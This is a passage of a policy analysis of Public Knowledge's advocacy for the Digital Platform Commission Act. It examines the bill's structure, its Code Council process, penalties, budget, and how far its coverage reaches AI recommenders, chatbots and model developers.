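# Public Knowledge, the Digital Platform Commission Act and AI oversight

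## Public Knowledge's case for a platform regulator and its 2022 endorsement

Public Knowledge is a consumer advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that works on free expression, open internet access and affordable communications. The Digital Platform Commission Act is a bill to create a federal agency for online platforms such as search engines, social networks and marketplaces. Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced it in 2022 and again in 2023, but no version has left committee. Public Knowledge began arguing for such an agency in 2018–2019 and endorsed Bennet's bill on the day he introduced it. Since 2023 it has argued that the same kind of agency should oversee artificial intelligence.

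Public Knowledge is a fairly small nonprofit that reported gross receipts of about $4.2 million on its 2023 tax return. In its funding disclosure, it says that charitable foundations supply most of its revenue and that it limits contributions from any one corporation to 10 percent of its annual budget. The Ford Foundation and the Democracy Fund each gave at least $300,000 in 2024, and the Ford Foundation (2025) has since approved $900,000 in general support through March 2027. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each gave at least $100,000 in 2024, and Amazon and TikTok gave smaller sums. The group therefore takes money from companies that its proposed regulator would oversee, and it acknowledges that some funders may disagree with its positions.

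### Rules in advance and lawsuits afterwards

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are mainly responsible for federal oversight of large technology companies. Both enforce antitrust law, which applies to every industry and forbids companies to monopolise a market unfairly or to merge in ways that harm competition. Jonathan Sallet of the Benton Foundation contrasts antitrust enforcers, who examine companies' past conduct case by case, with sector regulators, who mostly write rules for the future and can pursue non-economic aims such as diversity of speech.

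If a dominant social network stopped its users from taking their contact lists to a rival, an antitrust enforcer would have to investigate, sue, prove harm to competition and persuade a court to order a remedy, which would bind only that company. A sector regulator could write a rule on exporting contacts that binds every platform it covers from a set date, and penalise breaches.

US agencies usually make such rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule and its reasons, and anyone may send in evidence and objections for a set period. The agency then responds to the significant comments and issues a binding rule. Companies can challenge the rule in court, where judges decide whether the agency stayed within its statute and explained its choices.

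Congress has often set up sector regulators as independent commissions. The president nominates several members and the Senate confirms them. They serve fixed terms, the statute limits how many may belong to one party, and by tradition the president keeps some distance from their decisions. The most relevant example here is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and cable companies. Jamison, in *Disbanding the FCC*, wants to close the agency but explains that Congress made it independent because experience with railroads and utilities had shown that investors need oversight that stays predictable from one administration to the next.

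### Feld's 2019 book

Harold Feld, a senior vice president at Public Knowledge, set out the group's argument most fully in *The Case for the Digital Platform Act* (Feld, 2019). He rejects two assumptions he found widespread in Washington: that government should regulate only after a market has clearly failed, and that only monopolies and utilities should have rules of their own. He notes that Congress created regulators for food and drugs, radio and the stock market because leaving those industries unsupervised did damage well beyond their own customers, even though a lack of competitors was not the main problem in any of them. Feld thinks leaving platforms unsupervised now does similarly broad damage, and that antitrust enforcers lack both the powers and the experience to deal with online harassment or political disinformation.

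Feld defines a digital platform as a service that people reach over the internet and that connects two or more sides of a market. At least one side must be open to the general public, and people on that side must be able to play several roles, such as watching and uploading videos. The service must also have strong network effects, meaning that it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. A broadcaster's value grows roughly in proportion to its audience, N. Feld looks for services whose value grows with N², which is about how the number of possible pairs of users grows, or with 2^N, which tracks the number of possible groups.

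Many of his rules would apply only to dominant platforms, and he found the existing tests of dominance erratic. The FCC once declared AT&T non-dominant in long-distance service with nearly 60 percent of the market, while a federal court accepted that Toys "R" Us had market power with about 20 percent. Platforms are harder still to classify, because many charge users nothing and straddle several markets. Feld's answer is the "cost of exclusion", an idea he takes from the scholars Rahul Tongia and Ernest Wilson. It measures what people lose when they are outside the network:

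cost of exclusion = V(n) / (N − n)

Here n is the number of people on the platform, N is the number who could plausibly use it, and V(n) is the total value of the network under whichever growth law fits.

If a platform has 100 potential users and its value is the square of its membership, it is worth 1,600 units with 40 members. Dividing that value among the 60 outsiders gives a cost of exclusion of about 27 units each, less than the 40 units of value per member. With 50 members, both figures are 50. With 80 members, the cost of exclusion rises to 320 units per outsider, compared with 80 units of value per member.

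The two figures always cross at the halfway mark, whatever the growth law, which gives some support to Feld's proposal to presume dominance once a platform has half of its potential users. He says the cost rises exponentially from there, but under the square law it rises steeply and smoothly, with no abrupt change at 50 percent.

Below that level, the regulator would decide case by case. Feld uses Twitter to show why. A business without access to Twitter loses a way to answer complaints and react to events as they happen, and the critics whom President Trump blocked lost the chance to respond to him directly, whatever Twitter's share of any market. The right remedy there might be just an explanation and a way to contest an arbitrary exclusion.

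The measure's main weakness is N, the number of potential users. To estimate it for an auction site, a regulator has to decide who counts as an auction customer, in which language and in which country. That is close to the argument over market definition that Feld hoped to avoid, though he presents the measure as a supplement to the usual tests.

For remedies Feld proposes a toolkit from which the agency would choose:

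- Data portability would let users move their information to a rival. A contact list is also information about the user's friends, so he would bar the new platform from marketing to them and let them delete it.
- Open interfaces would let competing services connect to a dominant platform.
- Non-discrimination rules would stop a platform from favouring its own products, and a rule adapted from telephone law would limit its use of data about the businesses that depend on it.
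- Structural measures include separating lines of business, limiting acquisitions and, as a last resort, breaking companies up. Feld calls breakups extremely difficult and expects the industry to consolidate again without further rules.

The list also covers fair licensing of essential patents, limits on stockpiling personal data, and due process for businesses that a platform cuts off.

Feld was less settled on who should enforce all this than later accounts suggest. The FTC already policed platforms but mostly acted after the fact. The FCC knew how to write rules for networks but might favour the telephone and cable companies it had always dealt with. Feld wrote that a new "Digital Platform Commission" was in many ways the cleanest solution. The main obstacles were political, such as the expense and the charge of enlarging the bureaucracy. When Public Knowledge launched the book on 8 May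 2019, it presented a new agency more firmly, as the best next step. Feld added that comprehensive legislation was still years away.

### Parallel proposals and the AT&T precedent

Others besides Public Knowledge have proposed a new digital regulator. *Annotated Bibliography* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) lists more than 20 works on the subject, including the 2019 report of the Stigler Committee on Digital Platforms. The committee, a group of more than 30 academics and other experts, recommended a single "Digital Authority" to set open standards, require data portability and help review mergers.

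A paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center had more influence on the bill. Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman (2020), in *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.*, proposed a Digital Platform Agency based on two common-law duties. The duty of care requires a business to take reasonable steps against the harm it might cause, and the duty to deal requires a business that others depend on to serve them on fair terms. The agency would develop enforceable codes of conduct with the companies, and could act alone if that failed. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, had written the foreword to Feld's book, and Gene Kimmelman was a former president of Public Knowledge.

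In May 2022 Public Knowledge added a historical argument, aimed at people who thought antitrust would be enough without a regulator. The best precedent for that view was AT&T. The Justice Department sued the telephone monopoly in 1974, and in a 1982 settlement the company agreed to give up its 22 local operating companies. Kramer (2022), in *A Lesson From the Landmark AT&T Breakup*, shows how much that settlement relied on earlier FCC work. In 1968 the commission ruled that customers could attach their own devices to the network. AT&T responded by requiring a "protective" connecting box and charging a monthly fee for it, and the FCC did not prescribe a standard plug until 1975. The commission also spent 14 years on rules that separated data processing from telephone service. By the time of the settlement, it was working out how rival long-distance carriers could reach local customers on equal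 terms. The court adopted most of this framework.

The FCC had been unwilling and perhaps legally unable to break up the company. Kramer therefore calls the choice between regulation and antitrust false. He expects the same to hold for interoperability, the ability of rival services to exchange messages and data. An order requiring Facebook to interoperate means little until someone decides which of its dozens of features it covers, and a regulator could test the combinations step by step.

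The AT&T case alone cannot prove that a breakup would fail without a regulator, and Kramer himself says that enforcers should not wait for one. The FCC's record is also worse than his conclusion implies. The commission once tried to keep new carriers out of ordinary long-distance service, until a court of appeals overruled it. The case supports having two separate bodies more than it supports trusting either one.

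### The bills and the endorsement of May 2022

Bennet introduced S. 4201 on 12 May 2022. LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022* (2022) page lists him as the only sponsor and shows one action, referral to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill would create a five-member Federal Digital Platform Commission with power to write and enforce rules for digital platforms. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat then in the House, introduced H.R. 7858 on 19 May. Public Knowledge described the House bill as "nearly identical", though Welch's version has 18 sections and Bennet's has 20.

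Senator Michael Bennet's office printed Feld's endorsement in *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022): "Public Knowledge is pleased to endorse this important bill." He argued that platforms had become vital to the economy and to democracy while facing almost no rules, and that a few companies dominated online life in ways the public could neither understand nor hold to account. He wanted a full-time "cop on the beat".

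In Public Knowledge's own statement that day, Feld also argued that an independent commission would resist attempts by a president of either party to manipulate online civic spaces for political advantage. He called the bill a first step and wanted Congress to pass it alongside privacy legislation and the pending bills to strengthen antitrust enforcement. A week later, in its statement on Welch's bill, Public Knowledge described the commission as part of a line of expert regulators going back to the 19th century. Feld expected its work to include acting against "dark patterns" (designs that trick users) and checking algorithms for signs that a platform favours its own products. In the headline, Public Knowledge urged the Commerce Committee to hold hearings.

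Wheeler and Phil Verveer, who wrote the Shorenstein paper with a third co-author, also supplied statements for Bennet's announcement, Verveer in a personal capacity. Wheeler singled out the "new agile regulatory model", which his own paper had proposed. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called the bill an important step and argued that state enforcement would not be enough in the long run. The endorsers were respected in communications law, but Wheeler and Verveer were praising a bill that contained their own ideas, so the list is weaker evidence of broad support than its length suggests.

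### What the bill took from the book

Public Knowledge said that the bill drew on concepts Feld was the first to articulate. Bennet's office did not mention Feld's book in its announcement, but the texts support much of the claim. The clearest evidence is the statement of purpose Feld drafted for Congress to use, which section 4 of the House text, the U.S. Congress' *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022* (2022), follows almost item by item.

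| Purpose in Feld's draft | Purpose in the 2022 bill |
|---|---|
| Access to platforms for civic engagement, expressive freedom, and economic and educational opportunity | The same, without expressive freedom |
| Access to government services and public safety | The same |
| Competition and innovation; reducing existing concentration and preventing more | Competition and innovation; preventing harmful concentration |
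| A competitive marketplace of ideas, with quality journalism and local information | A competitive marketplace of ideas, without the reference to journalism |
| Protection from unfair practices by platforms or their users, and from threats and harassment | Protection from unfair practices by platforms |
| No equivalent | Fair, transparent and safe algorithmic processes |

The change in the third row matters most. Feld wanted Congress to declare that existing concentration was too high and that the agency should reduce it, but the bill commits the commission only to preventing concentration.

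The 2022 bill kept the cost of exclusion in a much more limited form, without the formula or the 50 percent presumption. According to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* (2022), the commission could consider several attributes when deciding which platforms were "systemically important" and needed extra rules, including market power, daily users, and whether exclusion from the platform would cause a person significant, immediate and demonstrable harm.

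The bill also covered a different set of companies than Feld had proposed. Its definition left out network effects and included services that sell their own goods directly, so an ordinary online shop could fall under the bill but outside Feld's definition. But the bill exempted small platform businesses unless the commission designated them as systemically important. Feld had wanted consumer protection and content rules to apply to small companies too. He pointed to the video of the 2019 mosque shooting in New Zealand, which kept resurfacing on large platforms partly because many small ones also hosted it.

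The bill lists subjects on which the commission must decide whether to write rules, including two of Feld's remedies, data portability and interoperability. The list omits patent licensing, structural separation, size limits and breakups. The commission might have been able to adopt some of these under its general rulemaking power, but Feld had advised Congress to spell out even the most drastic tools because he thought agencies tend to underuse powers that are in doubt.

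Other parts of the bill came from elsewhere. The duty of care and the duty to deal match the Shorenstein proposal by Wheeler and colleagues. So does the Code Council, an advisory body that would draft codes and standards for the commission and has the same name in both. The bill places the two duties in a "sense of Congress" passage, which sets out what the commission should do where practical but does not by itself impose any duty on platforms.

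The bill uses two devices that Feld had criticised. He thought it was a mistake for the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to let companies petition the FCC to stop applying a rule, because incumbents filed such petitions repeatedly to exert pressure. The bill gives platforms a similar right, although a petition lapses if the commission does not grant it within 18 months. Feld had also warned that a general clause preserving antitrust law no longer works. The 1996 Act had such a clause, but in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court declined to add an antitrust duty to Verizon's existing duty under the Act to share its network with rivals, partly because the FCC was already actively enforcing the Act's rules. Feld wanted Congress to state whether each regulatory tool displaced antitrust law, but the bill has only a general clause.

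## How the proposed commission would work

Bennet reintroduced his bill as S. 1671 on 18 May 2023, with Peter Welch, by then a senator, as co-sponsor. The U.S. Congress' *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) leaves the content of most rules to the commission. It mainly specifies who would write them, by what procedure, and what could happen to a platform that broke them.

### Five commissioners on the FCC model

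Section 6 takes much of its wording from the FCC's founding statute, now in the U.S. Code's *Federal Communications Commission* section. The president would nominate five commissioners to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and choose one as chair. No more than three could belong to the same party, but three would also be a quorum, so one party's members could meet and decide without the others.

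Commissioners could not hold another job. They, their staff and their close relatives could not own shares in a company that the commission significantly regulates, or in a direct and substantial competitor. The commission could waive the share ban for an employee whose interest is minimal, but not for a commissioner.

Like the FCC statute, the bill sets no grounds on which a president may remove a commissioner. It does not stagger the first five terms, so all five would end together if the Senate confirmed the commissioners at about the same time. FCC commissioners whose terms have ended must leave by the close of the next session of Congress. The bill applies that limit only to commissioners who fill a vacancy partway through a term, so anyone who had served a full term could stay until the Senate confirmed a successor. Section 6 refers to a provision in section 9(e) on repealing rules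 while seats are vacant, but section 9 has no subsection (e).

### Which companies it would cover

*Defining and Regulating Online Platforms* (Cho and Zhu, 2023) reported that no federal statute defined "online platform" in August 2023, so the commission's reach would depend on the bill's own definition. Section 3 covers online services that act as intermediaries "between users" and between users and sellers, including services that sell their own goods or content. Section 5 gives the commission jurisdiction over any such platform that people in the United States provide or use, if it affects interstate or foreign commerce.

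Read strictly, the word "and" in that definition would exclude a shop whose customers never interact with each other. Bennet's office uses "or" in its *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2023), which suggests that the sponsors meant either kind of interaction to be enough.

Section 3 exempts three kinds of business:

- **Small platforms.** The Small Business Administration would have 180 days after enactment to define a "small digital platform business". The bill gives no figure for revenue, staff or users.
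- **News organisations.** The exemption covers an entity whose main purpose is to deliver news that it writes, edits and reports itself. A newspaper would qualify, but a service that mostly links to other publishers' articles probably would not.
- **Businesses that sell little online.** A hardware chain would be exempt if online sales were a trivial part of its business. If it ran its web shop through an affiliate, the shop would count as a platform and the chain would not. The same applies to any online service that is "otherwise segregable" from its owner, which might describe a good many retailers' websites.

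The commission could narrow its reach further through forbearance. Under section 5(d), it could decline to exercise jurisdiction over a platform or class of platforms because of their size, revenue, market share or other attributes, and could reverse that decision later. For example, it could leave mid-sized hobby forums alone without asking Congress to amend the statute.

Section 12 would give platforms the right to petition against individual rules. The commission would have to explain its answer in writing, and if it granted a petition, state commissions would also have to stop enforcing the rule.

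The bill reverses the FCC's default on forbearance petitions. The FCC has a year to act on a petition, or 15 months with an extension, and if it does nothing, the petition is granted. Under section 12 of the bill, a petition would instead lapse after 18 months, or 21 with an extension, so a company would gain nothing if an overworked agency missed the deadline. The company could file again, though, so the bill only partly addresses Feld's complaint about repeated petitions. Section 12 also lists no criteria for granting a petition, whereas the FCC has to apply statutory tests.

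### A rule's path through the Code Council

Section 8 creates the Code Council, which would draft codes of behaviour and technical standards but could not make rules itself. Its 18 members would be:

- six representatives of platforms, at least three of them from systemically important platforms or associations that include them;
- six people from public interest groups, universities and other bodies without commercial ties;
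- six technical experts in fields such as engineering, data science and media studies.

The commission's chair would appoint the council's members to staggered three-year terms, with the commission's approval. Only the platform representatives could work for regulated companies, so a Google engineer could not take a technical seat. This rule limits industry to a third of the council but also excludes many of the people who know these systems best. The bill sets no voting threshold. If a simple majority is enough, the platform representatives would need four votes from other members to pass a proposal and three to block one.

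Suppose the commission wanted a standard for exporting a user's contact list from one social network to another. Through the council, it would go like this:

1. The commission opens the process. It can act on its own initiative, on a petition from the public or a platform, or after a council vote. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet describes the council as able to start the process too, but under section 8(e) its vote only allows the commission to do so.
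2. The council takes submissions from anyone interested, publishes the factual record and drafts a standard. This is where members would argue about file formats and about how much a contact list may reveal about a user's friends.
3. Between 180 and 360 days after the start, the council votes on whether to recommend the draft. It may attach minority views.
4. The commission publishes the comments it receives over a period of 45 to 90 days.
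5. The commission adopts, changes or rejects the draft and gives its reasons in public.
6. If it wants a binding standard, it issues one through notice-and-comment rulemaking.

The council vote and comment period take at least 225 days (180 + 45), or about seven and a half months, and at most 450 days (360 + 90), or about 15 months. Neither figure includes the time the commission takes to decide, for which the bill sets no deadline. The bill's limits of 45 to 90 days apply only to comments, although the Office of Senator Michael Bennet treats them as a deadline for the decision. The rulemaking takes additional time and may need a second round of comments. A contested standard could easily take two years, which is slow for a procedure that supporters called agile. Once a standard was in force, the commission would have to review it at least every five years.

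The commission could also write rules without the council, so the council would have as much influence as the commissioners chose to give it. Section 9 lets the commission write rules to carry out the Act, as long as it tailors them, where appropriate, to a platform's size and dominance, and section 8 preserves that power. Unlike the agency in the Shorenstein Center's *Appendix 3* (2020), part of the proposal by Wheeler and colleagues, the commission would not have to wait for cooperation with the companies to fail.

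### Systemically important platforms

Section 10 requires the commission to designate a platform as systemically important, and so open to extra rules, if it meets all four of these criteria:

- the platform is open to the public on one side;
- its users engage significantly with one another, for example through groups or shared posts;
- it does business mainly across state or national borders;
- its operations have significant economic, social or political effects nationwide.

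Most of the commission's discretion would come from the fourth criterion, which it would have to define through notice-and-comment rulemaking. Besides market power, daily users and the harm of exclusion, the commission could consider a platform's ability to shape the spread of news and how much small businesses depend on the platform to reach customers.

The second criterion could exclude Google Search from the designation, despite its enormous economic and political effects, unless the commission interpreted "engagement among users" broadly. Large social networks meet the criterion easily, but people who use a search engine mostly interact with the search engine and not with each other. The ordinary rules would still apply to Google Search without the designation.

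The bill's timing also creates a problem. No platform can qualify as systemically important until the commission has finished its rulemaking on nationwide effects, so the commission cannot properly fill the three council seats reserved for such platforms before then. Yet section 5 sets a deadline for several decisions of 180 days after the Senate has confirmed three commissioners, and the commission is supposed to take the council's advice on some of those decisions "as appropriate".

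### What the commission would have to do

Bennet's supporters often describe the bill by the subjects it lists, such as interoperability and algorithm audits. For most of these subjects, the commission would only have to decide whether to make rules.

| Subject | What the bill requires | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Age-appropriate design code, section 5(c) | Establish it by rule | 180 days |
| Age verification standards, section 5(c) | Begin developing them | 180 days |
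| Data portability and interoperability, section 5(b) | Decide whether to make rules | 180 days |
| Fairness, audits and explainability of algorithmic processes, section 5(b) | Decide whether to make rules | 180 days |
| Public risk assessments on harmful content, section 5(b) | Decide whether to make rules | 180 days |
| Clear terms of service, data for outside researchers and disability access, section 5(b) | Decide whether to make rules | 180 days |
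| Designation of systemically important platforms, section 10 | Designate every platform that meets the criteria | None |

The rules under section 5(b) would apply only to systemically important platforms. The commission could consider interoperability for six months, vote against it and still comply with the Act. This discretion is a weakness from Public Knowledge's point of view, because Feld's 2019 toolkit treated interoperability and data portability as central remedies, but it also lets the commission avoid rules that turn out not to work.

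The design code is the main exception. Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023) noted that the United Kingdom and California already had such codes. The commission's code would have to set design and privacy requirements and prohibit certain features and data practices, but the bill does not specify the features or an age limit. The commission would also choose which companies must follow the code.

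The timetable for the code is tight. The commission would write the first draft itself, which saves the council's 180 to 360 days, but it would still have to take comments for at least 45 days, publish its reasons and issue a rule. That leaves at most 135 days for everything else, and the commission might not yet have hired its staff.

### Information, research and mergers

Section 14 lets the commission investigate how platforms run their businesses and obtain "full and complete information necessary, including data flows" from them and their parent companies. Section 6 exempts the commission from the White House budget office review that federal agencies normally need before collecting information from many companies at once. Systemically important platforms might also have to file annual reports and answer specific questions.

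The commission could ask a social network for internal tests of its recommendation algorithm and compare them with the company's public statements, whereas outside critics usually see only what the company chooses to publish. Section 14 does not mention subpoenas, however, so if a company refused, the commission would presumably have to issue an order against it and then enforce that order in court.

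Under section 13, a research office with at least 20 employees would study platforms and fund outside researchers, who would have to publish their findings. The commission would also set up a pilot programme to give vetted nonprofit researchers access to data it had collected. It would have to keep users' identities out of public view and make every effort to avoid harming the platforms' business interests. The bill does not specify what happens if an embarrassing finding would harm those interests.

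Section 6 would let the commission recruit unpaid software engineers and data scientists to monitor platforms. The idea is adapted from radio law, which lets the FCC use volunteers to watch for violations on the amateur and citizens band frequencies.

The commission would advise the existing antitrust agencies on mergers. Companies must already notify the FTC and the Justice Department before large deals. Under section 15, the commission would receive the same notice whenever a systemically important platform was buying or being bought, and it could ask for more information and send a recommendation. The antitrust agencies would have to give the recommendation "substantial weight". They could also rely on it to oppose a deal that breaks no antitrust law but conflicts with one of the commission's purposes, such as a competitive marketplace of ideas. It is unclear how they would win such a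 case, because they normally have to persuade a judge to stop a merger, and the bill does not explicitly make these purposes a ground for a court to block one.

Section 11 of the House version, U.S. Congress' *HR 7858* (2022), barred any transfer of a digital platform unless the commission found that it served the public interest, although the commission could exempt classes of platforms. Bennet's 2022 bill gave the commission an advisory role, according to Hendrix's *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate* (2022). The two bills differed on whether the commission could stop a merger by itself, although Public Knowledge called them "nearly identical."

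Except on mergers, section 11 requires the commission to consult any agency investigating or regulating platforms' effects on consumers, competition or democracy, and requires that agency to consult the commission, but it gives neither a veto.

### Complaints, lawsuits and fines

A person who claims that a platform has harmed them could complain to the commission or sue in a federal district court under section 16. The commission would forward a complaint to the platform, which could settle it or answer in writing. If the platform did not settle, the commission would have to investigate, and it could order the platform to pay damages. Many of these investigations would have to end within 180 days of the complaint. The commission could not dismiss a complaint just because whoever filed it had suffered no direct harm, so an advocacy group such as Public Knowledge could file one.

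State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents, so others could still enforce the commission's existing rules even if its members had little interest in doing so. Anyone affected by a commission decision could challenge it in a federal court of appeals within 30 days.

Under section 17, the commission could order a platform to stop a violation or compensate victims. A platform that broke the law knowingly would also owe a civil penalty. Each violation, and each day it continues, counts separately. The commission would set penalties high enough to deter future violations, up to an annual maximum of 15 percent of the platform's global revenue in the preceding year.

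Section 10 sets separate fines for late annual reports. A platform would owe $10,000 a day for the first 30 days, a total of $300,000. A company with $200 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 47 seconds. After that, the commission could set an amount "for each subsequent day", up to 1 percent of the previous year's global revenue, which would be $2 billion for that company.

The wording leaves open whether the $2 billion limits each day's fine or the total. If it limits the total, a platform could owe at most $2.0003 billion for one late report. If it applies daily, a report 45 days late could cost $300,000 plus 15 × $2 billion, or slightly more than $30 billion. The fine would then exceed the annual maximum for knowingly breaking the law, because the 15 percent cap covers only penalties under section 17. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted a late report to cost more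 than deliberate violations, so the $2 billion probably limits the total.

Recent Supreme Court decisions complicate collecting any penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud in its own proceedings, because the defendant had a right to a jury. In June 2026 the Court upheld the FCC's fines by 8 votes to 1. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the cases differ because nobody has to pay an FCC fine until the Justice Department has proved the case afresh before a jury.

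S. 1671 predates both decisions and does not specify who would impose its civil penalties or whether a jury would hear the case first. In its one-page summary, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), Bennet's office expected the commission to "assess fines". If the commission could collect them on its own authority, a platform would have a strong argument under *Jarkesy*. Congress could avoid most of this risk by copying the FCC's procedure, which would let a platform refuse to pay and wait for a trial. A platform facing a $30 billion penalty would have good reason to do so.

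### Budget and review

Section 20 authorises the following amounts:

| Fiscal year | Authorised amount |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million |
| 2025 | $300 million |
| 2026 | $450 million |
| 2027 to 2032 | $500 million a year |

The bill would authorize a total of $4.05 billion over ten years, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The first four years, worth $1.05 billion, have already passed, so a new version of the bill would need new dates. Even at its full size, the commission would be small compared with the companies it oversaw. The maximum annual penalty for the $200 billion platform is 60 times the commission's largest annual budget.

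Under Section 19, a ten-member panel would independently review whether the commission works and whether it should continue to exist. The president and the four party leaders in Congress would each choose two members. The president could not set up the panel until five years after enactment, and the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

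## How far the bill reaches AI, and what Public Knowledge wants AI oversight to do

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he supported regulating AI and creating a new agency for it. Bennet and Welch introduced S. 1671 two days later, and Axios reported that the hearing had given Bennet's idea momentum. Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023) described the proposed commission as a regulator for AI providers as well as digital platforms.

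Altman's testimony probably did not prompt the bill's AI provisions, because Bennet was already working on AI policy. In April he had introduced a bill for a cabinet-level task force to find gaps in federal AI policy. A week before the reintroduction, he introduced another bill that would require federal agencies to appoint officials to oversee the use of AI and other new technologies. On 21 June he argued for the commission in a Senate floor speech, which his office summarised in *On Senate Floor, Bennet Makes the Case for a New Federal Body* (2023). In September he asked Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, for an independent agency to oversee AI, according to Akin's *Sen. Michael Bennet (D-CO) Calls For Creation of Independent AI Agency* (2023).

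### What the 2023 text added

Welch's 2022 House version of the bill already mentioned machine learning, but only as a way to choose what users see. The table compares its U.S. Congress text with S. 1671.

| Provision | 2022 House text | Added in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, section 2 | Nothing on AI | Generative AI threatens to magnify the harms that platforms cause |
| "Algorithmic process", section 3 | A computation that orders, recommends or withholds information | A computation that makes a decision or generates content |
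| "Digital platform", section 3 | Includes services that offer their own goods and services | These now include "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes" |
| Possible rules for systemically important platforms, section 5(b) | Fair and transparent algorithms; public risk assessments of harmful content, with outside audits of the assessments | Audits, accountability and explainability of the algorithms themselves; risk assessments that include harm from algorithms |

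The 2022 definition of an algorithmic process covered software that ranked posts but did not clearly cover software that wrote them. The new definition covers both. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senator Bennet Proposes Federal Commission to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that the new definition makes no exception for automated processes that also involve people. A system for removing posts would therefore count even if an employee approved each removal.

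The commission would have jurisdiction only over digital platforms, so the wider definition does not put every algorithm under its control. A hospital that used AI to read X-rays would be running an algorithmic process, but it would not be a platform. The Hill's *Colorado senator proposes special regulator for Big Tech and AI* therefore overstated the commission's scope when it described a regulator for "the development of artificial intelligence".

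Akin's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023) also overstated the changes. The law firm wrote that the new version would require certain platforms to conduct audits and public risk assessments, but the commission would decide whether to require either, and risk assessments were already on the 2022 list.

In the finding on generative AI, the sponsors predicted that AI would worsen the platform harms listed earlier in the bill, such as damage to small businesses and local news, addiction, disinformation, loss of privacy and discrimination. They did not mention dangers that a model might pose without any platform, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.

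### A recommender, a chatbot and a model supplier

The bill clearly covers a social network's recommender, the software that chooses posts for each user's feed. The network connects users with one another and with advertisers, so it is a digital platform, and a large one would almost certainly qualify as systemically important. The commission could then require an outside audit of, for example, whether the feed hides links to a rival service. The 2022 text would already have allowed most of this. The new wording mainly extends the bill to decisions about accounts, such as automated suspensions, and to posts that the network generates itself.

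A consumer chatbot is much harder to classify. It generates content, and the 2023 definition of a platform mentions generated content. But if the "and" in the U.S. Congress text means that a platform must also connect its users with one another, a chatbot that doesn't connect them is not a platform.

There are two good arguments against that reading, though neither is conclusive. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet uses "or" in its summary, and the sponsors had little reason to add generated content to the definition unless they wanted to cover services like ChatGPT. But a court would start from the bill's own words, and the Congressional Research Service, which summarises bills for the U.S. Congress, also kept the "and". Adding generated content would also have some effect even on the strict reading, because the definition would then cover a chatbot built into a social network.

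Even if a chatbot is a platform, the section 5(b) rules might not apply to it, for the same reason they might not apply to Google Search. Designation as systemically important requires engagement among users, and a chatbot's users mostly talk only to the software. Hundreds of millions of daily users would not change this, because the number of users counts only towards the separate requirement of nationwide effects. A chatbot with busy group conversations, or a popular directory of bots that users had made for each other, would be more likely to qualify. The commission might also argue that section 10 lists the platforms it must designate without forbidding it to designate others, but the section contains no standard for doing so.

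The commission would still have some power over a chatbot that was a platform but had not been designated systemically important. It could investigate the company, act on complaints and write general rules under section 9, such as a rule against bots that pose as human therapists. It could also apply the age-appropriate design code, which may be its most useful tool, since Bennet told Axios he was concerned about AI's effect on children. But if the commission used section 9 to require audits, the company could object that Congress had reserved algorithm audits for systemically important platforms.

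The third case is a developer that sells access to its model only to other businesses. Those businesses' software sends requests to the model over the internet and receives answers, so the public never deals with the developer. The bill's definition of an online service includes a "back-end online-support system", which could cover this arrangement. The developer's customers may also count as users, since section 10 refers to "business users", although the summary from Bennet's office refers to "consumers". But these customers don't deal with each other through the model. The developer is therefore outside the bill on the strict reading, and would almost certainly escape the extra rules on the looser one.

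The commission could try to reach such a developer through its customers. If an online marketplace used the developer's model to answer shoppers' questions, the commission could demand test results from the marketplace. Section 14 also lets the commission demand information from companies that control a platform or that a platform controls, but not from an independent supplier. So the marketplace would have to get the results from the developer, and it might lack the bargaining power to do so.

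The commission's power to question an AI developer therefore depends heavily on who owns the developer. Google develops AI models and owns YouTube, so the commission could ask it directly about a model that YouTube used. If YouTube bought an equally capable model from an independent company, the commission would have no clear right to question that company. This is an odd result for a bill that its supporters presented as AI oversight, because a model's risks do not depend on who owns its developer.

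### What the bill leaves out

S. 1671 does not license AI developers or require safety tests before a model's release. It sets no threshold of computing power or capability above which a model needs special scrutiny, and no rules for protecting models from theft. Section 6 mentions a "licensee" who is the subject of a complaint, but nothing in the bill creates a licence. The word is probably left over from the FCC's statute.

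The commission might be able to require some testing by rule. One of its purposes would be to ensure that platforms' algorithmic processes are "fair, transparent, and safe", and the sense-of-Congress passage favours anticipating risks. A rule requiring a social network to test a new AI feature on adult volunteers before offering it to teenagers would fit both. A rule requiring every company to get approval before releasing a powerful model would be much harder to defend, because it would apply to developers that are not platforms and create a permit system Congress had never mentioned.

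### Public Knowledge on AI, from 2018 to 2025

Public Knowledge's interest in AI oversight is older than Feld's book. In 2018 Ryan Clough, then its general counsel, called in *The Inevitability of AI Law & Policy* for an expert authority to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. He thought this would help build public trust in the technology and protect vulnerable groups from discrimination.

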